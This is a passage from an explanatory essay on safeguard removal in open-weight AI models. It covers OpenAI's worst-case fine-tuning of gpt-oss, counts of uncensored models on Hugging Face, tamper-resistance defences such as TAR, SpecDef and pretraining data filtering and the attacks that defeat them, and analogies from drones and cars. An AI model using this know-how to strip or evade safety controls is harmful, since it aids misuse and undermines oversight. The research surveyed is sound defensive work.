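On one biology test, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. The first score alone would have made the model look harmless in this area.

Overall, though, the altered model did not outperform o3. It scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

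Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and giving the model a browser. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets before pretraining, but this seems to have had little effect on what the finished model could do.

#### Hacking

On the hacking tests, by contrast, the extra training produced only a slight improvement that could have been chance. The original gpt-oss had never refused any of these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it got hints. The altered model failed mostly for mundane reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early on an approach that was working.

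The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but making them on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because it concluded that the model would add at most a little to the biological abilities already available in open-weight models.

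#### How far to trust the result

The study has several weaknesses, most of which OpenAI acknowledged. Its training dataset was fairly small and its tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have achieved more with the model. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in a real attack. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since it was deciding whether to release its own product, although SecureBio's involvement reduces this concern a little.

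The researchers did not give the other open-weight models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. That underestimate would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so correcting it would strengthen OpenAI's case for release.

I find the comparison with existing models less reassuring than it sounds.

Even if every maker shows that its new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, the small increases can add up to a very dangerous model. OpenAI itself gave this warning and said makers should consider the total risk as well as the added risk.

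The result is also from August 2025, and it applies to one model. By September 2026, Stokel-Walker reports, Anthropic's researchers had found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known web browser flaws in 12% of attempts. The tests were different, but models had clearly become better at hacking since OpenAI's study, in which every model failed on the simulated networks. Each new release therefore needs its own worst-case test, which Tse and colleagues now consider necessary before a maker publishes a model's weights.

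### How many altered models are public?

Most owners who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has already altered. Four counts give a rough idea of how many altered models there are, though they measure different things.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched Hugging Face for keywords that suggest a model has lost its safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) started with known examples and traced the models and datasets related to them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, separated altered models from repackaged copies of them. Stokel-Walker's figure covers models labelled as having had their safeguards removed.

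| Source | Period covered | Count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | 8,608 repositories | Broad keywords, including "roleplay" |
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | 11,598 models | Includes models that never had safeguards |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies | An AI model sorted them, with no human check |
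| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | More than 6,500 models | Depends on how uploaders label their models |

The figure from 10a Labs is probably the most useful, because it doesn't count every repackaged copy as a new alteration. A few thousand originals is a small share of the more than 2 million models on the site, but the number was growing quickly. People published about 89 a month until November 2025, when a tool that automated much of the work became available, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

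The copies are smaller than the original altered models and easier to run on an ordinary computer. They also make altered models harder to get rid of, because they often remain under other accounts or on other sites if Hugging Face deletes the originals.

#### How much do people use them?

Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of altered models, but one user may download the same model many times, for example by running it on a new rented server each day. By comparison, one popular unaltered model had 38.4 million downloads on its own. Five accounts were responsible for about 61% of the altered models' downloads. One altered model had around 216,000 downloads, according to *what does abliteration actually cost*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

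The total from Lin and colleagues calls for more caution. The most downloaded model on their list, with over 19 million downloads, had no safeguards to remove because Mistral released it without any.

Models labelled as having had their safety training removed generally do comply with more unsafe requests. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five originals. On average, the altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals.

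Some developers build these models into other software. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on the code-sharing site GitHub and classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could have had either lawful or harmful uses. Most don't seem very popular. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, and these applications had about 11,600 stars in total, or roughly seven each.

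### Lawful reasons to alter a model

Developers routinely change models' weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models fine-tuned from other models accounted for 21% of Hugging Face downloads. Most of their developers presumably wanted a model better at a particular job or language.

Some owners remove a model's refusals on purpose because it refuses too much. A novelist may want a convincing poisoner, and a nurse may need to know which dose of a drug is lethal. Their problem is much like that of the airline that could not fly a drone around its own planes. Model makers now test for excessive refusals. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, includes "over-refusal" among its safety measures and reports that K2-Horizon does worse on it than the rival Kimi K3.

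Refusals can also reflect a government's wishes. In 2025, the American AI search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons. OpenAI's study lists this version among the "uncensored" models already available, although Perplexity's purpose had little to do with weapons or hacking.

Researchers need altered models too. OpenAI had to remove gpt-oss's refusals to measure the worst case for the model, and Young published most of the altered models from the generation study so that others could check the results. Security teams have a similar need when they test their own systems, since a model that refuses to write an attack is little help in finding out whether the attack would work. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's hacking abilities can benefit defenders, though they criticise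 its weak safeguards.

Download counts don't record why people wanted the model, so they don't show that most downloads are for lawful purposes. Even a lawful use can break the terms of a model's licence.

The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the tool simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, was more worried about distribution. He accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thought that offering altered models to everyone was different. Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code, but not altered models with a more general purpose. In early October 2026, the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had openly marketed for offensive hacking. In November, the same creator still had other altered models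 on the site.

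## Can open weights be made hard to alter?

No known method stops an owner from changing downloaded weights, but a model's maker may be able to make changing them harder. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They expect a defence, at most, to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to undo a safeguard by changing a model's weights, so calling a model tamper-resistant doesn't mean much unless the amount of effort is specified.

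### How researchers measure the effort

Most tests assume an attacker who has the weights and can train them in any way, but can't afford to build a comparable model from scratch. Researchers measure the attacker's training in tokens or steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of text.

Researchers also have to decide what to test after the attack. Some test whether the model still refuses harmful requests. TamperBench, a set of tests by Hossain and colleagues, scores each answer from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Other researchers test what the model knows, usually with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to biological weapons. The questions are fairly harmless and stand in for more dangerous knowledge.

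The altered model also has to stay useful, or the attacker has gained nothing. When Hossain and colleagues looked only for the most harmful version of the model Qwen3-8B, they got one that would agree to almost anything but do it badly. Its accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. TamperBench therefore counts an attack only if the model loses no more than a tenth of its original score on that test.

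Any defence can look good when it is tested only against weak attacks. Developers have often reported that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other teams tested them. TamperBench tries 40 variations of each attack on each model and keeps the most harmful result.

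### Training a model against simulated tampering

Ordinary safety training rewards a model for refusing in its current state. A defence called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) rewards it for still refusing after an attack. During training, the maker repeatedly runs a short harmful fine-tuning of its own, measures how harmful the result is, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack does less damage. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give the full objective. In simplified form, the maker looks for the weights that minimise:

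(average of H(a(θ)) over all a in A) + λ × U(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, A is the set of simulated attacks the maker has chosen, and a(θ) is the weights after attack a from that set. H measures how strongly the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals. U measures how much worse the unattacked model has become at handling harmless text. The maker sets the number λ to control how much usefulness counts.

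A model that refuses everything on release but complies after a short attack has a high H, so training pushes the weights away from that state. The difficulty is A, because the maker has to choose the simulated attacks before release and can use only short ones, since training runs them over and over. A real attacker chooses a method after release and can train for as long as the money lasts.

Other defences allow the harmful training but try to ruin the result. One of these, SEAM, trains the model so that adjustments that make it more harmful also make it worse at ordinary tasks. An attacker would then get a model that agrees to help but can no longer do much well.

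### What TamperBench found

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of the same Llama 3 model, each with a defence added by other researchers. The team applied nine kinds of tampering. Two used harmless training data, to imitate a careless developer, and six used harmful data. The ninth disturbed the model's internal activity while it was running, without changing the weights.

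Every model, defended or not, was vulnerable to at least one attack. The worst score for each model was above 0.74, and for undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters it was between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller experiment, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter.

Of the five defended models, TAR did best, lowering the worst score by 0.12 from the original model's 0.88. But even before any attack, the TAR version scored about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of that loss came from answers that weren't in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers. Few people would choose to download such a model, so there would be little point in releasing it.

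The team then made another 21 defended versions itself by applying seven defences to each of three models. Two of the defences badly damaged the Llama models without making them safe. TAR lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and mostly harmless data. After the researchers tuned it, a defence called Booster cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but on a Llama model it cut the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model in this comparison scored at least 0.82. A defence like this might protect against a careless developer whose data contains a few bad examples, but it does very little against someone who is deliberately trying to remove the refusals.

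### Retests of earlier defences

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) examined fifteen defences in *A Few Steps Further* and concluded that each is designed for a limited attacker. Some, for example, protect the model against small changes to its weights or internal activity, and others against a short simulated attack. Nothing maintains that protection once the weights have changed more than the maker planned for.

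They tested this on four models by attacking six of the defences with further training. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, though the smallest increase was only 0.022 on the 0-to-1 scale. The average increase was 0.372. Under the most aggressive training, the defences made almost no difference to one Llama model: its six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version finished at 0.528.

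A defence called VAA was a partial exception. It kept the harmfulness score of a model named Zephyr below 0.07 throughout the attack. However, it also lowered Zephyr's general ability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack began, and nobody knows whether it would have withstood a longer attack. On Qwen3-8B, VAA let harmfulness rise, but the model lost nearly half of its general ability in the process, which is a kind of success for its maker.

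Developers have responded by making the simulated attacks stronger. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that a defence called PATCHER keeps its lead over other methods as the attacker takes more finetuning steps on a fixed amount of data. PATCHER's developers ran this test themselves, and the history of such tests is a reason for caution.

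In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues tested models protected by TAR or SEAM against two well-known attacks that involve no training. The attacks raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test. On one set of requests, the stronger attack succeeded 85% of the time against an unprotected Llama model, 73% against SEAM and 26% against TAR.

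These rates somewhat favour the attacker, since they count a request as successful if any of up to 96 altered versions of the model answered it. Searches that used less compute still recovered most of the effect. TAR's 26% is a real improvement on 85%, but Kuo and colleagues found that such defences generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions.

SEAM and TAR trained the models to withstand fine-tuning, but the harmful knowledge was still in the weights, so attacks that suppressed refusals in another way could reach it. Kuo and colleagues added their own protection against these attacks, which cut the success rates by 10% to 20% but left many of them high.

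### Making harmful training slow or unstable

A maker can also interfere with an attacker's training. Training is meant to reduce an error by moving the weights in steps, and the attacker chooses the size of each step. If the maker can make the error change very sharply as the weights move, a large step overshoots and wrecks the model, while a step small enough to avoid this makes almost no progress.

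In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used this to build a defence called SpecDef. It changes some of the weights so that the error becomes extremely sensitive to any further change, and compensates elsewhere so that the model's answers stay the same. Applying it to a 20-billion-parameter model takes less than 15 seconds. When the defence was set to a high enough strength, fine-tuning ruined a Llama model at every training speed the team tried. The defence itself changed the model's scores on general tests by about a percentage point at most. Ten earlier defences failed under the same kind of attack.

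The paper then proves that an attacker who understands the method can undo it. Let M be the largest amount by which any of the model's layers can stretch a signal, which SpecDef raises to slow training. An attacker who makes the model about k times larger can reduce M to its k-th root:

M → M^(1/k)

If the maker raises M to 1,000,000, an attacker can bring it down to 1,000 by doubling the size of the model, or to 100 by tripling it. The maker can keep raising M, but the attacker's work grows much more slowly. In an experiment on a small model, the attacker had to make the model about 4 times larger to overcome one strength of the defence, and about 10 times larger when the defence was 100 times stronger. Even then, each training step took less than three times as long.

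The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, under standard assumptions about how neural networks are built. It doesn't rule out every possible defence, but it means makers can't get a security guarantee just by strengthening these methods.

Rosati and colleagues see more promise in SpecDef for preventing accidents, when nobody is trying to undo the defence. But SpecDef currently blocks all fine-tuning, including harmless fine-tuning. This would stop a careless developer from weakening the model's refusals by mistake, but it would also stop them from adapting the model to a new job, which is one of the main reasons people want open weights.

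### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

All of these defences start with a model that already contains the dangerous knowledge. Some developers have tried to remove it, which researchers call unlearning. Tse and colleagues report that these techniques have tended to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best ones.

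A maker could instead keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full data and the others on data with material related to biological threats filtered out.

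#### The filter

The team used another language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents about the biology they wanted to exclude. Their filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. The stronger version of the filter removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase.

The weaker version did the same in the main phase. In the final phase, it passed flagged documents to a small AI classifier that could tell the targeted material from ordinary biology, so it removed only 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

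#### The tests

A model can get 46% of the questions in WMDP-Bio right by always choosing the longest answer, while random guessing would get 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second test of 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each possible answer separately so that it can't compare them.

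On that second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

#### Resistance to fine-tuning

The researchers then tried to restore the excluded knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific text about those topics for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this training throughout, and the researchers put their resistance at more than ten times what defences added after pretraining had achieved.

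The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, as a careless developer might with other harmless text. The filtered models' scores on the biology tests did not improve. A competing defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics, quickly failed under the same fine-tuning.

The filtered models lost their lead against only one attack, which altered a model's internal activity directly without changing its weights. It was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice test, and a version of circuit breaking withstood it better. The same attack failed when the models had to rate each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it brought out general tricks for picking the right option instead of knowledge of biology, which would explain the difference, but they didn't confirm this.

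#### How much is 305 million tokens?

It sounds like a lot of text, but pretraining used 550 billion tokens:

550,000,000,000 ÷ 305,000,000 ≈ 1,800

The attack therefore needed only about 0.055% as much computation as pretraining. It took roughly 17 hours on two high-end processors.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. Anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run a few thousand more.

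### Why filtering can't secure a refusal

A language model can't recall a detailed fact about a virus unless it has learned it. If only a few documents contain that fact and the filter catches them all, the model will lack the fact unless it learns it later.

Agreeing to a request is different because it doesn't depend on any particular fact. A model learns to follow instructions from a huge number of harmless examples, and it uses the same general ability to follow a harmful one. A maker can't delete some set of documents and get a model that helps with chemistry homework but refuses to help with poison. The maker has to train the model to refuse, and an owner can undo that with more training.

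The evidence broadly fits this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other projects that filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. Both found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate with hostile prompts. O'Brien's team tested models from one of those projects and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

Filtering doesn't always work for knowledge either. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best on whole fields of science or engineering and poorly on narrower topics. OpenAI's filtering of biology data for gpt-oss, for example, had little effect. Casper and colleagues also regard filtering out hacking knowledge as an open problem, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

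#### Supplying the missing information

An owner can also give a filtered model the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. When the prompt included the summary, the filtered models did well, even though they had never learned the facts in training.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using the summary, so the two defences worked better together. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

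This matters less if the attacker has to find the right document first, because a person who has found it can read it without the model's help, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. It matters more if the model can search the web itself, or can combine twenty papers that the attacker would not have understood. The questions tested only whether a model could find an answer in a short passage, so they don't show how much it would help with a harder task.

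### Does the filtering result hold up?

Two later studies attacked the *Deep Ignorance* models in other ways. In one of them, SpecDef, the strongly filtered model reached 60% on WMDP-Bio after about 126 steps at the fastest training speed. That is far fewer than 10,000 steps, although O'Brien's team used a different version of the test and a different attack. Models protected by the other nine earlier defences reached 60% even sooner at that speed, after about 20 to 66 steps.

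Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the result more directly in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026). They found a low-compute way to rewrite a model's weights that leaves its answers unchanged but affects how quickly it learns. They then compared the filtered and unfiltered models after 293 steps of training on WMDP-Bio questions.

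| Model | Accuracy on questions used in training | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The rewriting removed the filtered model's advantage on the questions it had trained on. It could also make the unfiltered model learn about as slowly as the filtered one, without removing any data. The paper concludes that, after accounting for this, filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance.

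The results don't fully support that conclusion. Scores on the questions used in training partly reflect how fast a model can memorise answers. On the other questions, which are a better test of knowledge, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models shrank from about 15 percentage points to 6. With only three runs of each attack, the experiment doesn't settle whether the remaining gap is a real advantage or chance. It does show that at least part of the original advantage came from something other than missing knowledge.

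The paper also proves that removing information can't by itself guarantee slow recovery. In one example, the input X is either +1 or −1, the correct answer is X, and the model's output is a × X, where a is its only weight. The maker releases it with a = 0, so the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. A single training step can change a to 1, after which the model is always right.

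Real models are much more complicated, but something similar could happen in them. A model with no information about a particular virus may still have learned enough general biology that the missing part is quick to add. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can still be useful, but they object to treating the absence of information as proof of resistance.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

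Filtering leaves the removed documents unused, but in *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of them. While a model was learning from filtered data, they regularly interrupted its training to make it worse at predicting the removed documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model had to be trained on to match an unfiltered one. Pretraining used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the attacker's token count can be calculated as a share of the pretraining total.

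| Parameters | Tokens to recover after filtering alone | Tokens to recover after filtering and suppression | Ratio | Second figure as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 | 0.015% |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 | 0.010% |

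Suppression did much better than filtering, and its lead grew with the size of the model. It had little effect on general ability, though it did some damage to the model's ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine. If the trend continues, suppression could be valuable in models hundreds of times larger.

But 2.09 million tokens is still a tiny amount of training. The last column is also less encouraging than the ratio, because the attacker's training did not rise as a share of pretraining as the models grew. Between the smallest and largest models, the tokens needed for recovery increased about fivefold, while pretraining increased about ninefold. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the largest model had a gentler form of suppression than the others.

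### What budget would a defence have to withstand?

Defenders can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to stop everyone. Many people who would spend $20 to remove a model's refusals would not spend $20,000, and some would not know how to do it. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues agree that high training costs would deter attackers with little skill or money, though not a state that wanted to develop weapons.

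The model in the earlier example cost $30 million to pretrain on 15 trillion tokens. At that rate, training on a million tokens costs roughly $2.

| Attacker's computing budget | Tokens of fine-tuning | Multiple of the *Deep Ignorance* attack |
|---|---|---|
| $610 | 305 million | 1 |
| $10,000 | 5 billion | 16 |
| $1 million | 500 billion | about 1,600 |

Even if a model of that size resisted as well as the *Deep Ignorance* models did, the tests would show only that it could withstand an attack costing about $600. That level of resistance would deter some impatient owners. But owners can also download a copy that somebody else has altered, so a defence has to withstand the most that anybody willing to publish an altered copy would spend. Hobbyists and small companies already publish thousands of altered models. To stop them, a defence would probably have to withstand at least $10,000 of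 computing, and perhaps several times that.

Well-funded groups are harder to stop. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. To stop such an attacker, a defence would have to withstand fine-tuning on hundreds of billions of tokens, and none of the studies described here tested close to that much.

An attacker who wants to restore missing knowledge has to pay for good training material as well as computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they think truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble because it requires rarer expertise. They estimate that gathering good data might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. That expense could bring filtering close to the level needed to stop hobbyists, even if computing remained cheap. It would not protect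 refusals, because removing them takes far less data, and much of that data is already public.

The availability of unprotected models also limits the value of any such defence. An attacker has no reason to spend $1 million on altering a protected model if an equally capable unprotected one is free to download. A single maker can make its own model more expensive to misuse, but it can make misuse in general more expensive only while its model is better than the unprotected alternatives.

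## What does a limit still protect against if the owner can remove it?

A removable limit mainly protects against people who never try to remove it. Careless owners run into it by mistake and usually stop. Impatient owners stop if the workaround is more trouble than the flight or the model's answer is worth. Determined owners, like the group behind the "1001" firmware, nearly always get past the limit, though they may have to spend some time and money. When the limit stops authorised owners, it prevents no harm and may cause some.

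How much protection this adds up to depends on how much of the harm each group would do.

### Counting harm instead of attempts

Suppose group i makes nᵢ risky attempts, each of which would cause harm hᵢ if it went ahead, and the limit stops a share pᵢ of them. Then:

share of harm prevented = Σ(nᵢ × hᵢ × pᵢ) ÷ Σ(nᵢ × hᵢ)

The Σ means adding up over all the groups. Here is an invented example with 1,000 attempts:

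| Group | Attempts | Harm per attempt | Share stopped | Possible harm | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 950 | 1 | 90% | 950 | 855 |
| Impatient | 45 | 1 | 50% | 45 | 22.5 |
| Determined | 5 | 200 | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | | 88% | 1,995 | 927.5 |

The limit stops 88% of attempts but only 46% of the harm, because five determined owners account for half of the possible harm. If each of their attempts did 2,000 units of harm instead of 200, the limit would prevent 12.5% of the harm. It would still stop 88% of attempts, so a maker that counted only blocked attempts would not notice the difference.

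In other cases, each owner who removes a limit does about the same amount of harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency investigated companies that sold equipment for removing emissions controls from diesel pickup trucks. Its report *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates that more than 550,000 trucks had their controls removed in about a decade, roughly 15% of those certified with them. The extra nitrogen oxides were equivalent to adding 9 million unaltered trucks to the road.

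That is a lot of pollution, but a truck without controls presumably pollutes about as much whoever owns it. If 85% of owners left the controls alone, the controls still prevented something like 85% of the pollution they were meant to prevent. (The true figure may be lower, since the EPA counted only trucks linked to its own investigations.)

Language models are probably closer to the invented example. Most bad answers do little damage, but a very small number could contribute to a disaster.

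### When a workaround is shared

If somebody publishes an easy workaround and all the impatient owners get past the limit, the share of harm it prevents in the example falls only from 46% to 45%. The change is small because the example assumes that impatient owners don't want to do anything more harmful than careless owners do.

That may be fair for drone pilots who want a better view, but it is less plausible for models, where the impatient group includes would-be fraudsters with no technical skill. If each impatient attempt would do 20 units of harm, the limit prevents 48% of all harm before the workaround appears and 32% afterwards.

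An altered AI model can also weaken protection for careless users. A careless drone pilot normally starts with the factory limits, but someone may choose an altered AI model because it runs on a laptop or a friend recommended it, and never see a refusal.

Altered copies are easy to find. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms, although their list included some models that never had safeguards. Some users don't need to download anything. 10a Labs found 110 applications that mentioned a connection to the messaging service Telegram, where a person can use an altered model by opening a chat.

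According to the EPA, sellers of truck software generally locked each copy to one vehicle, so every removal meant another sale. By contrast, an altered AI model can gain another user without anyone having to pay again.

Suppose a fifth of the careless attempts in the original example come from people using an altered copy. The limit then stops 72% of careless attempts instead of 90%. With the impatient owners also getting through, it prevents 37% of the harm. If every careless user started with an altered copy, it would prevent 2.5% of the harm.

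### Preventing accidents

Accident prevention is the best-supported benefit, and much of the evidence comes from cars. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, required 1974 models to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had pulled out or fastened their seat belts. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a survey at 138 sites, in which 59% of drivers of 1974 cars wore a belt, compared with 28% of drivers of 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and a light. In a second study, in 19 cities, the rates were 67% and 28%.

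Nobody assigned the cars at random, but people who bought cars a year apart are unlikely to differ that much. This is fairly strong evidence that a block can do far more than a warning, even if the owner can disconnect the block. But the effect faded as many owners disconnected it.

Geller and colleagues later observed 1,579 cars at university car parks. According to their 1980 abstract, reprinted in Behaviorist Book Club's *Seat belt usage*, every driver with a working interlock or continuous buzzer wore a belt. But people had disabled 62% of these systems, and only 15.9% of the drivers in those cars wore belts. These figures imply that about 48% of all drivers in cars built with such systems wore belts. Some of them would have worn a belt anyway, and they had the least reason to disable the system.

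Ownership also seems to affect whether a warning works. In a study of rental cars, drivers wore seat belts on about half of their trips when the car had a buzzer and light, compared with 23% when it had neither. A study of privately owned cars found no significant effect from the same kind of warning. The Transportation Research Board attributes part of the difference to renters being less likely to disable a device in somebody else's car.

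A limit can work on less cooperative people while it is in place. Alcohol interlocks, for example, require a breath test before the car will start. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* (Voas, 2014) cites two reviews which found that interlocks reduced repeat drink-driving offences by about 64% while fitted. Nearly all studies found no lasting benefit after the interlocks were removed.

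Ignition interlocks had support that a drone's geofence or a model's refusal lacks, including regular service visits and records that a court could check. Even so, among New Mexico drivers with interlocks who were arrested again, 76% were driving a different car. A model's owner can similarly get around its limits by downloading another model.

Filters released with open weights probably help in the same limited way. Tse and colleagues accept that anyone can turn the filters off, but say the filters still prevent accidental misuse and give developers a starting point for their own safeguards.

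### Adding delay

Small obstacles can change what mildly reluctant people do. Behaviorist Book Club summarises later experiments in which drivers who had not been wearing belts faced either a short delay before they could shift gear or an accelerator that stayed stiff until they buckled up. Their belt use reached 100%. But those drivers could end the nuisance in a second by doing what the designers wanted, so the result is weak evidence about people determined to do the opposite.

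A removable limit can delay a determined owner, but the delay protects others only if his opportunity passes before he gets around the limit. A pilot who needs two days to get around a block may miss the wildfire he wanted to film, and a drone that won't start can give police time to reach its operator.

Delaying the removal of a limit protects less with a downloaded model, because the model will still work next year. The delay also ends for everyone as soon as one person publishes an altered copy. An "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 Pro was on offer within three weeks.

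### Making removal evidence of intent

An owner who has removed a drone's geofence can't easily claim to have entered closed airspace by accident. Akemann's lawyers argued that he had relied on the geofence, which they couldn't have done if he had removed it.

American law already treats the removal of emissions controls this way. The Clean Air Act prohibits anyone from knowingly removing or disabling them after a vehicle is sold, with civil penalties of up to $4,819 for an individual in 2020. Prosecutors also brought criminal cases, mostly against sellers and garages. But in January 2026 the Justice Department told them to drop all pending criminal cases over such tampering, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. The department had adopted a disputed legal theory that tampering with the software was only a civil offence, and an owner's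 intent matters less without the threat of prosecution.

A removed limit is weaker evidence of bad intent for models than for drones. People alter models for research and fiction, some developers weaken refusals by accident, and a person who downloads an altered copy may not know it was altered. Investigators also have to find the copy, and they usually need a suspect and a computer first.

The attempts a limit blocks can be informative if somebody records them. Voas reports that drivers whose alcohol interlocks stopped them more often were more likely to reoffend after the devices were removed. But a model on a private computer can refuse 500 requests for help with a weapon without anyone but its owner knowing.

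### Stating a norm

An owner who runs into a block also learns that other people consider something unacceptable. There is little evidence that this works on its own. According to the Transportation Research Board, early advertising campaigns for seat belts were largely ineffective, while laws and well-publicised enforcement produced large gains in belt use. In 2002, belt use was 80% in places where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted, and 69% in the other states. The states may have differed in other ways, but studies within individual states also found that fines and tickets helped.

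People who already agree with a rule are the most likely to leave the limit on. Intelligent speed assistance, for example, warns drivers who exceed the speed limit or, in supportive versions, helps to slow the car. *Quantifying the Foregone Benefits of Intelligent Speed Assist* cites trials in which supportive versions reduced speeding by up to 53%, but also a study in which drivers' attitudes strongly predicted whether they intended to override the system.

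A warning can communicate a norm as clearly as a block can, so communicating a norm is a poor reason to block anything. Warnings alone seemed to deter few pilots in the 2018 Embry-Riddle study.

### False confidence

People may take less care when they think a device will protect them. The best-known evidence comes from child-resistant caps, which American regulators began requiring on aspirin and some other medicines in the early 1970s. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* found no drop in poisoning rates for the products with caps. It suggested that some parents were leaving the caps off, and that a "lulling effect" had increased poisonings from related products without safety caps.

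The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) reached a much more favorable conclusion. Its *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* estimates that child-resistant caps on aspirin and oral prescription medicines had saved about 700 children. The estimate accounts for the general decline in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much medicine people used. The agency was judging the kind of rule it enforces. But it was also counting deaths, which caps could prevent without greatly reducing the number of poisonings.

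It is therefore plausible that limits create false confidence, but the evidence doesn't show that this harm usually outweighs the protection they provide. There is even less evidence for drones and models. A developer might assume that a model's refusals will survive fine-tuning and skip the safety tests, and a pilot might likewise rely on a drone's built-in limits and skip the airspace check. How often either happens is unknown.

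### The burden on legitimate users

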